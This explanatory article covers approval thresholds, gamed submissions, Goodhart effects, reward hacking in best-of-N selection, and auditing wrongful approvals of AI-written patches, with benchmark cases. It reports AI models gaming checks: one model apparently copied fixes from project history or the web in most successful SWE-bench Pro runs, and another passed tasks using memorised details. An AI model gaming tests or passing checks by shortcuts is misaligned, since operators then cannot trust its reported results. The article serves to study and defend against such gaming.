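| | Ineffective products | Effective products | Effect of loosening the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Below the critical threshold** | None enter | Some stay away | Fewer good products lost, still no false accepts |
| **Above it** | Some enter | All enter | Fewer good products lost, more false accepts |

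The best threshold is therefore never below the critical one. A product that exactly matches existing ones passes at the same rate regardless of how many patients are in the trial, so its maker would run the smallest trial allowed. The critical threshold is the cost of that trial divided by the revenue, which is Tetenov's C/R.

A regulator who looks only at submitted products can misjudge the effect of a change to the test. In some of the simulations by Hossain and colleagues, loosening a strict test raised the failure rate among effective products that went to trial, because it drew in products that were only slightly better than existing ones and often failed. Losses still fell across all effective products, including those not submitted under the strict test.

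Hossain and colleagues then collected rough public figures for three classes of drug. Median fixed costs were $648 million for cancer drugs, $141 million for cardiovascular drugs and $886 million for vaccines. They found that the usual 5% threshold is close to the critical threshold at around the median revenue in each class. For a cancer drug that earns about $5 billion, the critical threshold is between 10% and 20%, so a 5% test may keep out effective drugs without preventing any false accepts.

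These figures don't show that current rules are about right. The fixed costs include research and development, much of which a company has already paid for by the time it decides whether to run a final trial. Bates and colleagues describe a "seemingly infinite supply of abandoned drug candidates", and the trial is the main cost of testing one of those. If a trial costs $50 million, as they estimate, the critical threshold for a cardiovascular drug with the median revenue of $3.56 billion is 1.4%. The 5% benchmark also describes a single test. The FDA typically expects two successful trials, and a placebo would pass both less than 0.1% of the time.

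A threshold loose enough to make low-revenue drugs worth testing would also make it profitable to test ineffective drugs with very large markets. Hossain and colleagues reply that an ineffective drug would rarely earn that much, because doctors and regulators would discover after approval that it didn't work. How much this limits the drug's earnings depends on how quickly they discover it.

### Submitters who do not know what they have

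The obvious objection to these models is that submitters often don't know whether their product works and may not be trying to maximize profit. Bates and colleagues concede that drug companies seldom know this. In *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents*, each company instead has its own estimate of the chance that its drug works, which the regulator cannot see, and the company may dislike risk.

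The problem is worse when companies are unsure whether their drugs work. In the opening example, where approval is worth $100 million, a company that knew its drug was useless would not run a trial. A company that gives its drug a 10% chance of working has a 12.5% chance of passing (0.1 × 0.80 + 0.9 × 0.05). It can expect $12.5 million from a $10 million trial, so it goes ahead. A company breaks even if its drug has a 6.7% chance of working. If every company that entered were at that point, 47% of approvals would be wrongful, compared with none if companies knew whether their drugs worked.

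This 47% is also the ceiling. For companies that care only about expected profit, the wrongful share can be at most

(aR/C) × (bR − C) / ((b − a)R),

where b is the chance that a sound submission passes. A ceiling exists because a company that pays for a trial must have at least some confidence in its drug. If the false-accept rate in the example fell to 1% while effective drugs still passed 80% of the time, the ceiling would fall to 9%.

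When submitters are unsure whether their work is sound, the operator therefore usually needs a false-accept rate below C/R. To guard against the worst mix of submitters, it should keep the ceiling at or below B/(L + B), the fraction of unsound approvals that the simple threshold rule tolerates. For the patch company, that fraction is 1 in 101. If a patch costs $2 to produce and earns $100, the false-accept rate would have to be about 0.02%, even if sound patches still passed 95% of the time. This is one hundredth of the 2% rate that deters contributors who know their patches are bad. Raising the production cost to $50 would allow a rate of about 1%.

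The wrongful share of approvals can also jump as the test loosens. One simulation has a small group of promising submitters, whose proposals each have a 30% chance of being ineffective, and a group of weak submitters nine times as large, whose proposals each have an 80% chance. The promising group starts submitting when the false-accept rate reaches about 16%, and the weak group when it reaches about 32%. An operator who loosened the gate from 16% to 30% would see the wrongful share rise only gradually, with no warning that it would jump when the weak group entered at about 32%.

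Risk aversion among submitters helps the operator. Bates and colleagues prove that a rule that deters submitters who care only about average profit also deters risk-averse ones. Some sound submitters may stay away too. With a $200 million trial and a drug that would earn $25 billion if effective, strong risk aversion lowers the ceiling on the wrongful share from 39% to 23% when one strict trial is enough, but only from 89% to 78% when one success in two trials is enough. The levels of risk aversion come from general economic research, not from drug companies' behavior, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

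None of this covers people who like to gamble on a small chance of passing or who barely notice the cost. A startup whose only drug is failing may gladly spend its investors' last $10 million on a 5% chance. A contributor may want a merged patch for their résumé, and a developer may set a coding agent to resubmit until something passes without looking at the bill. A modest fee won't stop them, so the operator has to link each submitter's attempts and limit how many they get.

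## When raising the threshold lets through a larger share of gamed results

An operator who can't stop people from submitting gamed results may demand a higher score instead. The threshold rule L/(L + B) supports this only if submissions with higher scores are more likely to be sound. Gaming can reverse that relationship, because people who game the score often score higher than people who work on the patch.

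Suppose the patch company's gate now gives each patch a score and approves everything above a cut-off. Of 10,000 patches, 9,900 are sound and 100 are gamed. The example leaves out honest mistakes. Scores in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, and the mean is 60 for sound patches and 80 for gamed ones. A gamed approval costs ten times what the company gains from a sound one, so the last column adds 1 for each sound approval and subtracts 10 for each gamed one.

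| Cut-off | Sound approvals | Gamed approvals | Gamed share | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4,950 | 98 | 1.9% | +3,970 |
| 70 | 1,571 | 84 | 5.1% | +730 |
| 80 | 225 | 50 | 18% | −275 |
| 90 | 13 | 16 | 54% | −145 |

As the threshold rises, the number of gamed approvals falls at every step, but sound approvals fall much faster. An operator who tracked only gamed approvals would mistakenly think the stricter cut-offs were working. The gate is worth running at a threshold of 60, but at 90 the company would do better to reject everything.

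At the company's earlier loss ratio of 100 to 1, no cut-off is worth using. The threshold rule requires 99.01% of the approved patches to be sound, but only 99% are sound before any cut-off is applied, and every cut-off lowers that percentage.

### The likelihood-ratio condition

The likelihood ratio of a score is how common that score is among sound submissions divided by how common it is among gamed ones. By Bayes' rule,

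odds of being sound = odds before scoring × likelihood ratio.

If the likelihood ratio rises with the score, any submission above a cut-off is more likely to be sound than any submission below it, so a cut-off is the right kind of rule. But in the example the ratio falls as the score rises. At a score of s it equals e^((70 − s)/5), which is 7.4 at 60, 1 at 70 and 0.14 at 80. The odds that a patch is sound are therefore about 730 to 1 at a score of 60, 13 to 1 at 80 and less than 2 to 1 at 90.

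With a loss ratio of 10 to 1, the company should approve a patch only if the odds that it is genuine are better than 10 to 1, which means a score below about 81.5. A lower cut-off of 60 still helps keep out honest mistakes, if those tend to score badly. About 200 patches score above 81.5, and 22% of them are gamed. Holding back all of these patches would raise the net gain from 3,970 to about 4,260. However, if the company published a ceiling, submitters would soon learn to aim for 80, so it is better to inspect patches with very high scores than to reject them automatically.

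Comparing average scores won't show whether raising the threshold increases the gamed share of approvals. Suppose gamed patches average only 50, ten points below the sound ones, but have a standard deviation of 15. This could happen if most attempts at gaming fail and a few score very high. Gamed patches then make up 0.5% of approvals at a cut-off of 60, 1% at 80 and 12% at 100. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove that when both groups have normally distributed scores, the group with the wider spread dominates the extreme scores, whatever the averages.

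### Heavy-tailed errors in the score

High scores can also become uninformative when nobody is gaming, because every score measures quality with some error. Suppose the score is the true quality plus an independent error. If the error is normal with a standard deviation of 10, an error of 40 points is 90 times as common as one of 50, so a patch with a very high score probably earned part of it. A heavy-tailed error produces extreme values much more often. With one common example, Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same scale, an error of 40 is only about twice as common as one of 50. At still higher scores the ratio approaches 1, and the score no longer helps to distinguish good patches from bad ones. (Heavy-tailed losses are a separate problem.)

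El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the tail of the error distribution determines whether over-optimizing a measure is useless or harmful. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, considered what happens as a gate's cut-off rises. If the error is independent of quality and sufficiently heavy-tailed, the average quality of approved submissions eventually falls back to the average of all submissions. If the error is light-tailed and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of approved submissions keeps rising.

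The assumption that error is independent of quality is doubtful when people game the score, since the submitter with the worst patch has the most reason to inflate the score. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops this assumption. In one of its examples, low quality tends to come with large errors, and raising the cut-off drives quality to its minimum. This happens faster when the error tail is lighter, the opposite of what the independent case suggests. An operator therefore can't declare a score safe just because its errors have light tails.

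### Evidence from reward models

Most of the experimental evidence comes from reward models, which score a language model's outputs. Gao, Schulman and Hilton showed in 2022 that optimizing too hard against an imperfect reward model makes the outputs worse by the true standard. In 2024, Kwa and colleagues found that scores from the two reward models they tested looked mostly light-tailed, although they conceded that real errors are probably not independent of quality.

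Best-of-N selection, a simple way to optimize, generates N outputs and keeps the highest-scoring one. This is roughly like approving only the top 1/N of outputs. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs.

| Output | Frequency | True acceptability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
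| Rare hack | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Among ordinary outputs, the score ranks good ones above mediocre ones. A random output has an average acceptability of 0.74, and the highest-scoring of four averages 0.84. The highest-scoring of 100 averages only 0.47, because a batch of 100 contains the hack 87% of the time.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) analyzed this rise and fall in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. According to their theorem, true quality either moves in one direction as selection gets stronger or reverses once. An operator with some correctly labeled outputs can therefore look for the turning point and stop there. Gui and colleagues conclude more cautiously that quality can reverse as many times as the relationship between score and quality does. If easy and hard tasks peak at different points, the combined curve may have several turns, and an operator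 who stops at the first decline could stop too early.

Gui and colleagues also measured how often reversals occur. Using public data on 13 reward models and five tasks, with 32 answers to each question, they checked whether answers in the top eighth of scores were correct more often than average. In 6 of the 65 combinations of model and task, they were correct less often, and all six involved writing code. With three of the reward models, choosing the highest-scoring of 32 programs lowered the chance of a correct one by 8 to 17 percentage points compared with choosing at random. The data date from 2024, so the frequency may differ for newer reward models. Still, a company that scores patches has more reason to worry than one that scores math answers.

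Detecting a reversal requires outputs whose correctness is already known. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) proposes a method that needs only the scores. It estimates how many outputs score near the maximum for each prompt and selects more cautiously when there are many. The paper reports better results than fixed strategies on math, multiple-choice and preference tasks. Gui and colleagues didn't test this method, but in their data the spread of the top scores predicted failures no better than guessing. A reward model's overall accuracy at ranking answers predicted failures almost as well as a check of the top scores did. Neither measure can rule out a reversal at higher scores, because a test with 32 answers per question provides very little information about the best answer in 10,000.

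### What a stricter gate costs honest submitters

Raising the cut-off can counter gaming if extra points are hard to gain. Suppose a patch is sound when its true score is at least 60, and every submitter can inflate a score by up to 15 points. A cut-off of 75 then admits exactly the sound patches. Hardt and colleagues proved in 2016 that, under certain assumptions about how difficult manipulation is, an operator who anticipates it can get close to the best possible accuracy.

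The higher threshold improves accuracy but harms honest people. Anyone with a true score between 60 and 75 now has to inflate their score to get an approval they deserved anyway. Milli and colleagues call this kind of harm the "social burden" of a classifier, and found that strict thresholds harm disadvantaged groups more.

The problem gets worse when some submitters can inflate their scores more than others. Hu, Immorlica and Wortman Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, give the example of college applicants, some of whom can pay for test preparation and sit the exam several times. Similarly, an agency with many AI coding agents might add 20 points to its patches' scores, while a volunteer can add only five. If a sound patch is one with a true score of at least 60, a cut-off of 80 is right for the agency but rejects volunteers' patches with true scores between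 60 and 75. Lowering the cut-off to 65 makes it right for volunteers but lets through agency patches with true scores as low as 45. At 72, the gate approves some unsound agency patches and rejects some sound volunteer ones.

Hu and colleagues found that if the operator has to treat everyone alike, even its best rule makes both of these errors. Subsidizing the disadvantaged group may not help, because the operator will adjust the rule in response. In some cases the subsidy benefits only the operator and leaves both groups worse off.

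A stricter cut-off can also lead people to do better work. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025) models people who can game, improve or do nothing. Suppose gaming costs $20 and adds 10 points, improvement costs $40 and adds 30, and approval is worth $100. With a cut-off of 60, someone with an unsound patch at 52 will game. With a cut-off of 70, gaming is no longer enough, so they improve the patch and reach 82. Someone with a sound patch at 62, who passed the lower cut-off without doing anything, now spends $20 on gaming. In the paper's model, where the gains are random, the stricter rule likewise steers unqualified people toward improvement, while some qualified people still manipulate their scores to get in.

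The result depends on improvement raising scores more than gaming does. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh also assume that the likelihood ratio rises with the score before anyone reacts. They warn that adjusting thresholds to equalize outcomes between groups can weaken the disadvantaged group's incentive to improve. An operator who anticipates people's reactions needs only small adjustments, which do less harm.

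### When to change the signal instead

Raising the cut-off lowers the gamed share of approvals when extra points are harder for gamers to earn than for sound submitters, and raises it when they are easier. In the opening example, gamed patches already score 80, so no cut-off can bring their share of approvals below the original 1%, and the company would need information that the score doesn't contain to reduce it.

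Suppose the gate adds a second check that 95% of sound patches pass and only 10% of gamed ones do, regardless of their scores. With the cut-off still at 60, the gate approves about 4,700 sound patches and 10 gamed ones. The gamed share of approvals falls from 1.9% to 0.2%, and the net gain rises from 3,970 to about 4,600. The 10% pass rate will hold only until submitters learn to pass the second check too.

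*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses a second signal that measures how unfamiliar an output is. In one case, a reward model scored a wrong answer at the 99.8th percentile. The answer was long, with many steps of mathematical reasoning, but it ignored the required format, and the second signal correctly marked it as unusual. This approach is less suitable when good work is also unusual, since an original patch could look as strange as a gamed one.

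Another option is to make the score more accurate for the best outputs. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Chasing the Tail* that a reward model that correctly ranks the top 10% of outputs can guide moderate optimization almost perfectly, even if it misgrades the rest. They had a language model compare pairs of excellent answers and add whatever distinguished them to the grading criteria. On health questions, training with the refined criteria raised a model's win rate against a stronger model from 21.7% to 34.4%. The language model that wrote the criteria also judged the winners, which may have inflated the gain, but scores on a separate medical benchmark also rose, from 0.30 to 0.35.

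Costly screening is useful when no better signal is available and the screen is harder to pass with a gamed result than with honest work. The company could require each contributor to submit a new test that fails on the old code and passes on the patched code. The author of a real fix can write one in minutes. Someone with a fake fix may have to solve the problem first, which could take more work than the $100 payment is worth. A flat fee doesn't separate the two this way because it costs both the same.

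The operator can also make each extra point less valuable. *Score-based mechanisms* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2024), a preliminary draft about scores that people can falsify at a cost, allows the approval rule to give each score a probability of approval instead of a fixed verdict. If approval is worth $100 to a contributor and the cut-off is 60, raising a patch's score from 59 to 60 gains them the full $100. If the chance of approval is instead 59% at a score of 59 and 60% at 60, the extra point is worth only $1, and contributors won't inflate their scores if each point costs them more than that. But the gate would reject a sound patch with a score of 60 40% of the time, and unlimited retries would eventually let everyone through. The rule therefore suits only gates where false rejects do little harm and the operator can limit the number of attempts.

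## Estimating how many approvals are wrongful

The examples so far gave the number of unsound approvals. A real operator doesn't know this number and can't get it from the gate's records, because a gamed patch and a sound one leave the same entry. The totals don't help either. The patch company's gate approves 8,600 of 10,000 patches a month, which fits 9,000 sound patches passing at 95% and 1,000 unsound ones passing at 5%. It also fits 8,000 sound patches passing at 95% and 2,000 unsound ones passing at 50%. The second case would mean 1,000 false accepts a month instead of 50, at a cost of $20 million.

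Collecting more records of the same kind won't reveal how many approvals are wrongful. Moya and colleagues show that training records, for example, can't be used to distinguish correct responses from accepted errors. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and Gangadharan (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, argue that outside mathematics and code nobody measures how far a verifier is from the true objective, so real improvement and hacking produce the same rise in reward. The benchmark audits below show that their exception for code is too generous. They avoided the problem by building an artificial setting in which an exact verifier could score every output. Most operators can't do that, but they can have someone check a random sample of approvals by a method independent of the gate.

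### Drawing the sample

Suppose 50 of the month's 8,600 approvals are false accepts, and the company audits 300 approvals chosen at random. On average the sample contains only 1.7 unsound patches, so the estimate is imprecise. Even if the auditors make no mistakes, the estimated number of false accepts has a standard error of about 37.

The company can get a more precise estimate by sampling more heavily where it expects more unsound patches. In the earlier example, 600 of the approved patches had passed only after a rerun, and they contained 40 of the 50 unsound ones. Auditing 100 of those and 200 of the other 8,000 cuts the standard error to about 24. The company must then weight each group's result by the size of the group. On average, the 100 rerun patches include 6.7 unsound ones and the 200 others include 0.25, so if the company just divided the total by 300, it would get a wrongful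 share of 2.3% and expect nearly 200 false accepts.

In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of sampling on AI models' answers to exam questions, grouped by the model's stated confidence. The models were often badly overconfident, but the estimates were still close to unbiased, because the grouping affects only their precision. With 200 human labels, the typical error was 2.5 percentage points when each group's share of the audits matched its size and 4.6 points when every group got the same number. That result doesn't apply to the patch company, whose rerun patches need more than their share of the audits because they are a small group that contains most of the unsound patches. Matching the audits to group size would put only 21 of the 300 on rerun patches and would barely improve on a simple random sample.

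### Judging the patches

Auditors need evidence that the gate didn't use, since rerunning the same tests would approve the same patches. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) describes PatchDiff, a tool that generates new tests to expose differences in behavior between a patch and the reference fix. This works on a benchmark, where a reference fix exists. A new patch has no reference fix, so the company needs a developer to reproduce the original fault and try inputs that the tests leave out.

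The auditors should also work blind, because someone who knows that a patch passed, or that a trusted colleague wrote it, may look less hard. The company can mix the approved patches with rejected ones and remove the names. When OpenAI audited the SWE-bench Pro benchmark, its engineers formed their own judgment of each task before they consulted the automated analysis.

### Correcting for the auditors' mistakes

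Auditors miss some unsound patches and flag some sound ones. Let d be the fraction of unsound patches that they flag, e the fraction of sound patches that they flag, and w the wrongful share. The fraction of audited approvals that they flag is then

f = dw + e(1 − w), which rearranges to w = (f − e) / (d − e).

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, apply it to 225 pregnant participants in an East African health study, 5.3% of whom tested positive on a rapid HIV test. The test detects 94.1% of infections but is also positive for 3.1% of uninfected people, so the corrected prevalence is 2.4%. The standard error is 3.7 percentage points, mainly because the false-alarm rate was estimated from only 32 uninfected people.

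The correction matters most when unsound approvals are rare. Suppose the patch company's auditors catch 80% of unsound patches and flag 2% of sound ones. In a random sample of 300 approvals, they would flag about seven, of which six would be sound. Without the correction, the company would estimate more than 200 unsound approvals among all its approvals. With the correction, the estimate is 37 if the auditors flag seven, 74 if they flag eight, and negative if they flag five. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, point out that negative estimates are common, and that people often apply the method as if the test's error rates were known, when they are estimates from data.

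It is simpler to have a second person try to reproduce each fault an auditor reports. Seven extra checks should remove most false alarms, and w is then roughly f/d.

Estimating d requires patches the company knows are unsound. It can hide past failures or deliberately faulty patches among the ones it sends to the auditors. Edwards and colleagues stress that the error rates must carry over to the new sample. An auditor who catches 80% of planted errors may catch a much smaller share of the patches a model has made to look correct.

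A language model could do the auditing more cheaply, but people would still have to measure its errors. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model judge correctly classifies 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones, and accepts 30% of all answers. Estimating the true accuracy to within an interval of ten percentage points takes about 200 human-checked examples, however many answers the judge reviews.

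Those human labels are often better used in a direct audit. Choi and colleagues had eight models judge one another, and the judge would have reduced the number of human labels needed in only 6 of the 56 pairings. One judge was right 84% of the time but would have required four times as many labels as a direct audit. High accuracy is easy when most answers are correct. An auditor who accepted every patch the company approved would be right 99.4% of the time. By Choi and colleagues' formula, a model judge that caught 80% of the company's unsound patches and flagged 2% of the sound ones would need more than five times as many human labels as a direct audit, even if running it were free.

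### When auditors find nothing

Suppose auditors check 300 approved patches and find none unsound. The point estimate is zero, but the true share of unsound approvals could easily be higher. If a fraction w of approvals is unsound, the chance that all 300 audited patches are sound is (1 − w)^300. This falls to 5% when w is about 1%, so the 95% upper bound is about 1%. A common shortcut for the bound is 3/n, where n is the number of audits.

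If 1% of approvals are false accepts and each costs $20,000, the average cost is $200 per approval, or $1.7 million a month. The company's actual loss of $1 million, from 50 false accepts, is well within that bound. A random sample of 300 approvals would have a 17% chance of containing none of those 50.

If auditors catch only half of the gamed approvals, the bound doubles to 2%, or $400 per approval, because 300 clean audits limit only the share that auditors can detect. In general, the bound after n clean audits is 3/(dn), where d is the fraction of gamed approvals that auditors catch. Dividing by d also corrects the estimate when auditors do find gamed approvals, as long as false alarms are negligible.

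| Unsound patches found in 300 audits | Point estimate | 95% upper bound | Upper bound if auditors catch half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% | 3.1% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% | 5.1% |

The point estimates in the table also double if auditors catch only half of the wrongful approvals they review. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* similarly advises readers of drug trials that report no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long.

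The upper bound shows how high the wrongful-approval rate could plausibly be, but it is the wrong number for calculating an expected cost. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) gives the example of Smith's newborn daughter, the first baby to test positive for a rare disorder after about 13,000 correct negatives. Her chance of having the disorder was 1.8% using the upper bound of 3/13,000 as the test's false-positive rate, 100% using zero, and 5.3% using the best estimate from all the available information. The supposedly cautious upper bound therefore understated her risk.

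The patch company could make a similar mistake in the other direction by putting the 1% bound into the threshold rule, which would make approving a typical patch look no better than rejecting it. Using an average instead requires an assumption about w before the audit. After 300 clean audits, two standard assumptions meant to be neutral give expected costs of $66 and $33 per approval. Winkler and colleagues warn that neutral assumptions give different results like these when nothing has been found, and they recommend using real prior knowledge instead. The company could use results from earlier audits, if conditions haven't changed.

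### Old audits and complaints

Conditions change once submitters adapt. Suppose an audit of 300 January approvals finds none unsound, and in February submitters discover the reusable trick from the first example, which lets 500 unsound patches through. About 5.5% of February's approvals are then unsound, although January's audit gave an upper bound of 1%. A fresh sample of 300 February approvals would contain about 17 unsound ones.

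Submitters can adapt to the auditors too. If they learn which extra inputs the auditors try, they can make patches that handle those inputs and fail on others. The detection rate d then falls, and audits may look cleaner while the number of unsound approvals rises. The company therefore needs a new sample each month, and it should measure d again using recently discovered gamed patches. (The number of audits worth buying depends on what they cost and what they prevent.)

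Counting complaints costs less than auditing, but it undercounts wrongful approvals. A developer has good reason to report a wrongful rejection but none to report a wrongful approval. The people harmed by a bad patch may not notice the fault or trace it to the patch. If 25 of the 50 false accepts cause a visible problem and engineers trace ten of those, the company will estimate the monthly cost at $200,000 instead of $1 million.

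Drug regulators face the same difficulty with side effects. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance advises companies not to use rates of spontaneous reports to classify how frequent a side effect is. *Missing data as data* compares two cities with no reported burglaries. Burglary is probably rare in a city where 99% of residents responded, but the zero is much weaker evidence if only 10% did. Known wrongful approvals still give the company a minimum count and realistic material for testing its auditors.

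### METR's maintainer study

METR's March 2026 study of AI-written patches used several of these methods. Four maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest, reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for issues in SWE-bench Verified. The newest models were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It appears that 31 of the patches had failed the benchmark's tests, since METR's per-model counts of passing patches add up to 265.

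The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they would in their normal work, and gave a reason for each rejection. METR didn't tell them who or what had written each patch. The baseline was 47 human-written patches. The maintainers saw each issue several times, with patches from different models, and METR found no sign that this made them stricter or more lenient.

METR reached its figure of roughly half unfit to merge by dividing the models' acceptance rates by the 68% rate for human-written patches. An acceptance rate of 34%, for example, becomes 50%. With failed attempts included, the models' merge rate averaged 24 percentage points below their benchmark score.

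METR's adjustment is the Rogan-Gladen correction with e at 32% and d at 100%, so it assumes that maintainers never accept an unsound patch. If they accepted 10% of unsound patches, the unfit share in METR's example would be 59% instead of 50%. The baseline is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. The true acceptance rate for human work could plausibly be from 54% to 80%, which would put the unfit share in the example between 37% and 57%. METR acknowledges that its error bars don't include this uncertainty.

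A patch can be unfit to merge without being gamed. The maintainers rejected some patches for poor style, some for breaking other code and some for not fixing the issue. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR's statement that "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections concerned basic functional errors, but honest mistakes can cause those too. The agents also had only one attempt and couldn't revise their work after feedback, as a human developer normally would, so METR does not claim to have found a fundamental limit on what the models can do.

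The setting was also artificial because maintainers had no automated checks to run, the issues were old, and they may have recognized some of the human patches. The study covered only three of the benchmark's twelve projects, and the gap between score and merge rate varied from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Newer models may do better or worse.

If the patch company used METR's figure of one half and counted $20,000 for each wrongful approval, it would estimate its losses at $86 million a month. That estimate is absurdly high because METR's figure includes untidy patches. The company should have its auditors record the reason for each rejection, as METR did, and estimate a separate loss for each kind of fault.

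Counting gamed passes takes a different kind of audit, one that examines how the model reached its answers. A blog post by Hyrax (2026) reports that Cursor, which makes a code editor, did this for Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. In 63% of its successful runs, the model had retrieved the fix from the project's history or the web. When Cursor blocked both sources, the pass rate fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, a loss of about 16% of the passes. If the report is right, the model could have solved many of these tasks without copying the fix. The share of passes that used an exploit can therefore be much larger than the share that depended on it.

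### Auditing the rejections

METR assumes in its main analysis that every patch that failed the tests was unfit. Its small check of 31 patches from 27 issues supported this, but the patches were not a random sample.

The contrasting figure of 59.4% for hard tasks comes from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). OpenAI chose the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs, and at least six engineers examined each one. In 35.5% of them, the tests required a particular implementation. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the task description, so a working fix that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description doesn't include. Another 5.1% had other problems.

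These percentages don't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked tasks that a model often failed. About 82 of the 138 tasks it picked are flawed, so the share for the whole benchmark could be anywhere from 16%, if the other 362 are all fine, to 89%, if they are all flawed. Checking a random sample of the 362 would narrow that range.

Overly strict tests can also lead to false accepts. OpenAI found evidence that models do better on tasks from their training data, because training gave them details that the tests require but the description omits. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the model's reasoning included information from the software's release notes about a parameter that the tests required. Such a pass, like a fix copied from git history, is not valid evidence of the skill a benchmark is supposed to measure.

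In February 2026 OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but it withdrew the recommendation in July after auditing the benchmark. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Investigator agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of the flagged tasks broken, and human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. Most of the flaws did not make the tests too lenient, but some tests checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. The agents classed this as the main flaw in 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks, and the engineers in 9.4%. Neither figure is a false-accept rate, because a task with weak tests can still receive sound patches. The audit may have missed some flaws, since neither the agents nor the engineers reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter didn't flag.

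Datacurve, the company behind a competing benchmark, audited individual SWE-bench Pro verdicts instead of tasks. VentureBeat reports that Datacurve found that roughly a third of the verdicts it reviewed were wrong, counting both wrongful passes and wrongful failures.

An operator therefore has to sample rejections as well as approvals. The patch company can estimate the cost of false rejects relatively easily, because 450 of its 1,400 rejected patches are sound. A random sample of 100 rejections would contain about 32 sound patches and give an estimate of around $90,000 a month, with a standard error of about $13,000. For the cost of false accepts, a simple random sample of 300 approvals gives a standard error of about $740,000.

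The company also needs the sample of rejections to calculate its false-accept rate, since auditing approvals gives only the share of approvals that are wrongful. If it estimates that 50 unsound patches passed and 950 failed, then about 5% of unsound patches get through. It can use that rate to forecast false accepts when the mix of submissions changes.

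## Losses that grow until the wrongful approval is discovered

The patch company can use an audit to find out how many unsound patches it has approved, but the cost of each one also depends on how long it stays in use. A patch that corrupts a few customer records a day does little damage if an engineer notices within a week, but a lot if nobody notices for two years.

The simplest model splits the loss into a fixed part F, which the company bears however quickly it reacts, and a monthly part m, which continues until someone discovers the fault. If discovery takes T months,

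loss = F + mT.

Suppose engineers have the same chance h of discovering a fault each month it remains. The mean time to discovery is 1/h months, and the average loss L is F + m/h. If F is zero, m is $2,000 and h is 10%, faults last ten months on average and cost $20,000 each, which is the company's usual figure. If gaming hides the fault and halves h to 5%, the average loss doubles to $40,000. The gate still approves 50 unsound patches a month, but their total cost rises from $1 million to $2 million, and the approval threshold L/(L + B) rises from 99.0% to 99.5%.

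The split between F and m affects how much the average loss rises when h falls. With F at $10,000 and m at $1,000 a month, the average is again $20,000, but halving h raises it only to $30,000. F also has to cover harm that discovery cannot undo, such as leaked customer data.

When some faults are easier to find than others, the operator has to average the times to discovery, not the monthly chances of discovery. If half of the company's false accepts have a 15% chance of discovery each month and half have a 5% chance, the average chance is still 10%. But the first half take an average of 6.7 months to discover and the second half take 20, so the overall average is 13.3 months and the average loss is about $26,700.

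### The backlog of undiscovered approvals

The company incurs most of this cost long after the approval. When the gate opens, the company has 50 undiscovered false accepts, which cost it $100,000 in the first month. The gate passes 50 more each month, so the backlog grows until engineers discover 50 a month. It then levels off at 50/h patches, where h is the share of the backlog discovered each month. If h is 10%, that is 500 patches.

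| Month | Undiscovered patches, h = 10% | Cost that month | Undiscovered patches, h = 5% | Cost that month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | $100,000 | 50 | $100,000 |
| 3 | 136 | $271,000 | 143 | $285,000 |
| 12 | 359 | $718,000 | 460 | $919,000 |
| 36 | 489 | $977,000 | 842 | $1,684,000 |
| Long run | 500 | $1,000,000 | 1,000 | $2,000,000 |

After three months, the costs with and without gaming differ by only 5%. An operator who judged the gate by its first quarter would miss most of the eventual cost and nearly all of gaming's effect on it.

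The backlog is more expensive when all of it comes from one exploit. Suppose a trick lets through 50 patches a month, and engineers find every one of them as soon as they spot the trick. If that takes ten months, the first month's patches have done ten months of damage, the second month's nine, and so on, for a total of $5.5 million. If it takes 20 months, the total is $21 million, because there are twice as many patches and each has been in use for about twice as long. With a constant monthly chance h of spotting the trick, and n patches a month, the average loss from the exploit is

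nm / h².

That is $10 million when h is 10% and $40 million when it is 5%. Halving the chance of discovery doubles the loss from a single patch but quadruples the loss from an open exploit.

### Why gamed results can stay hidden longer

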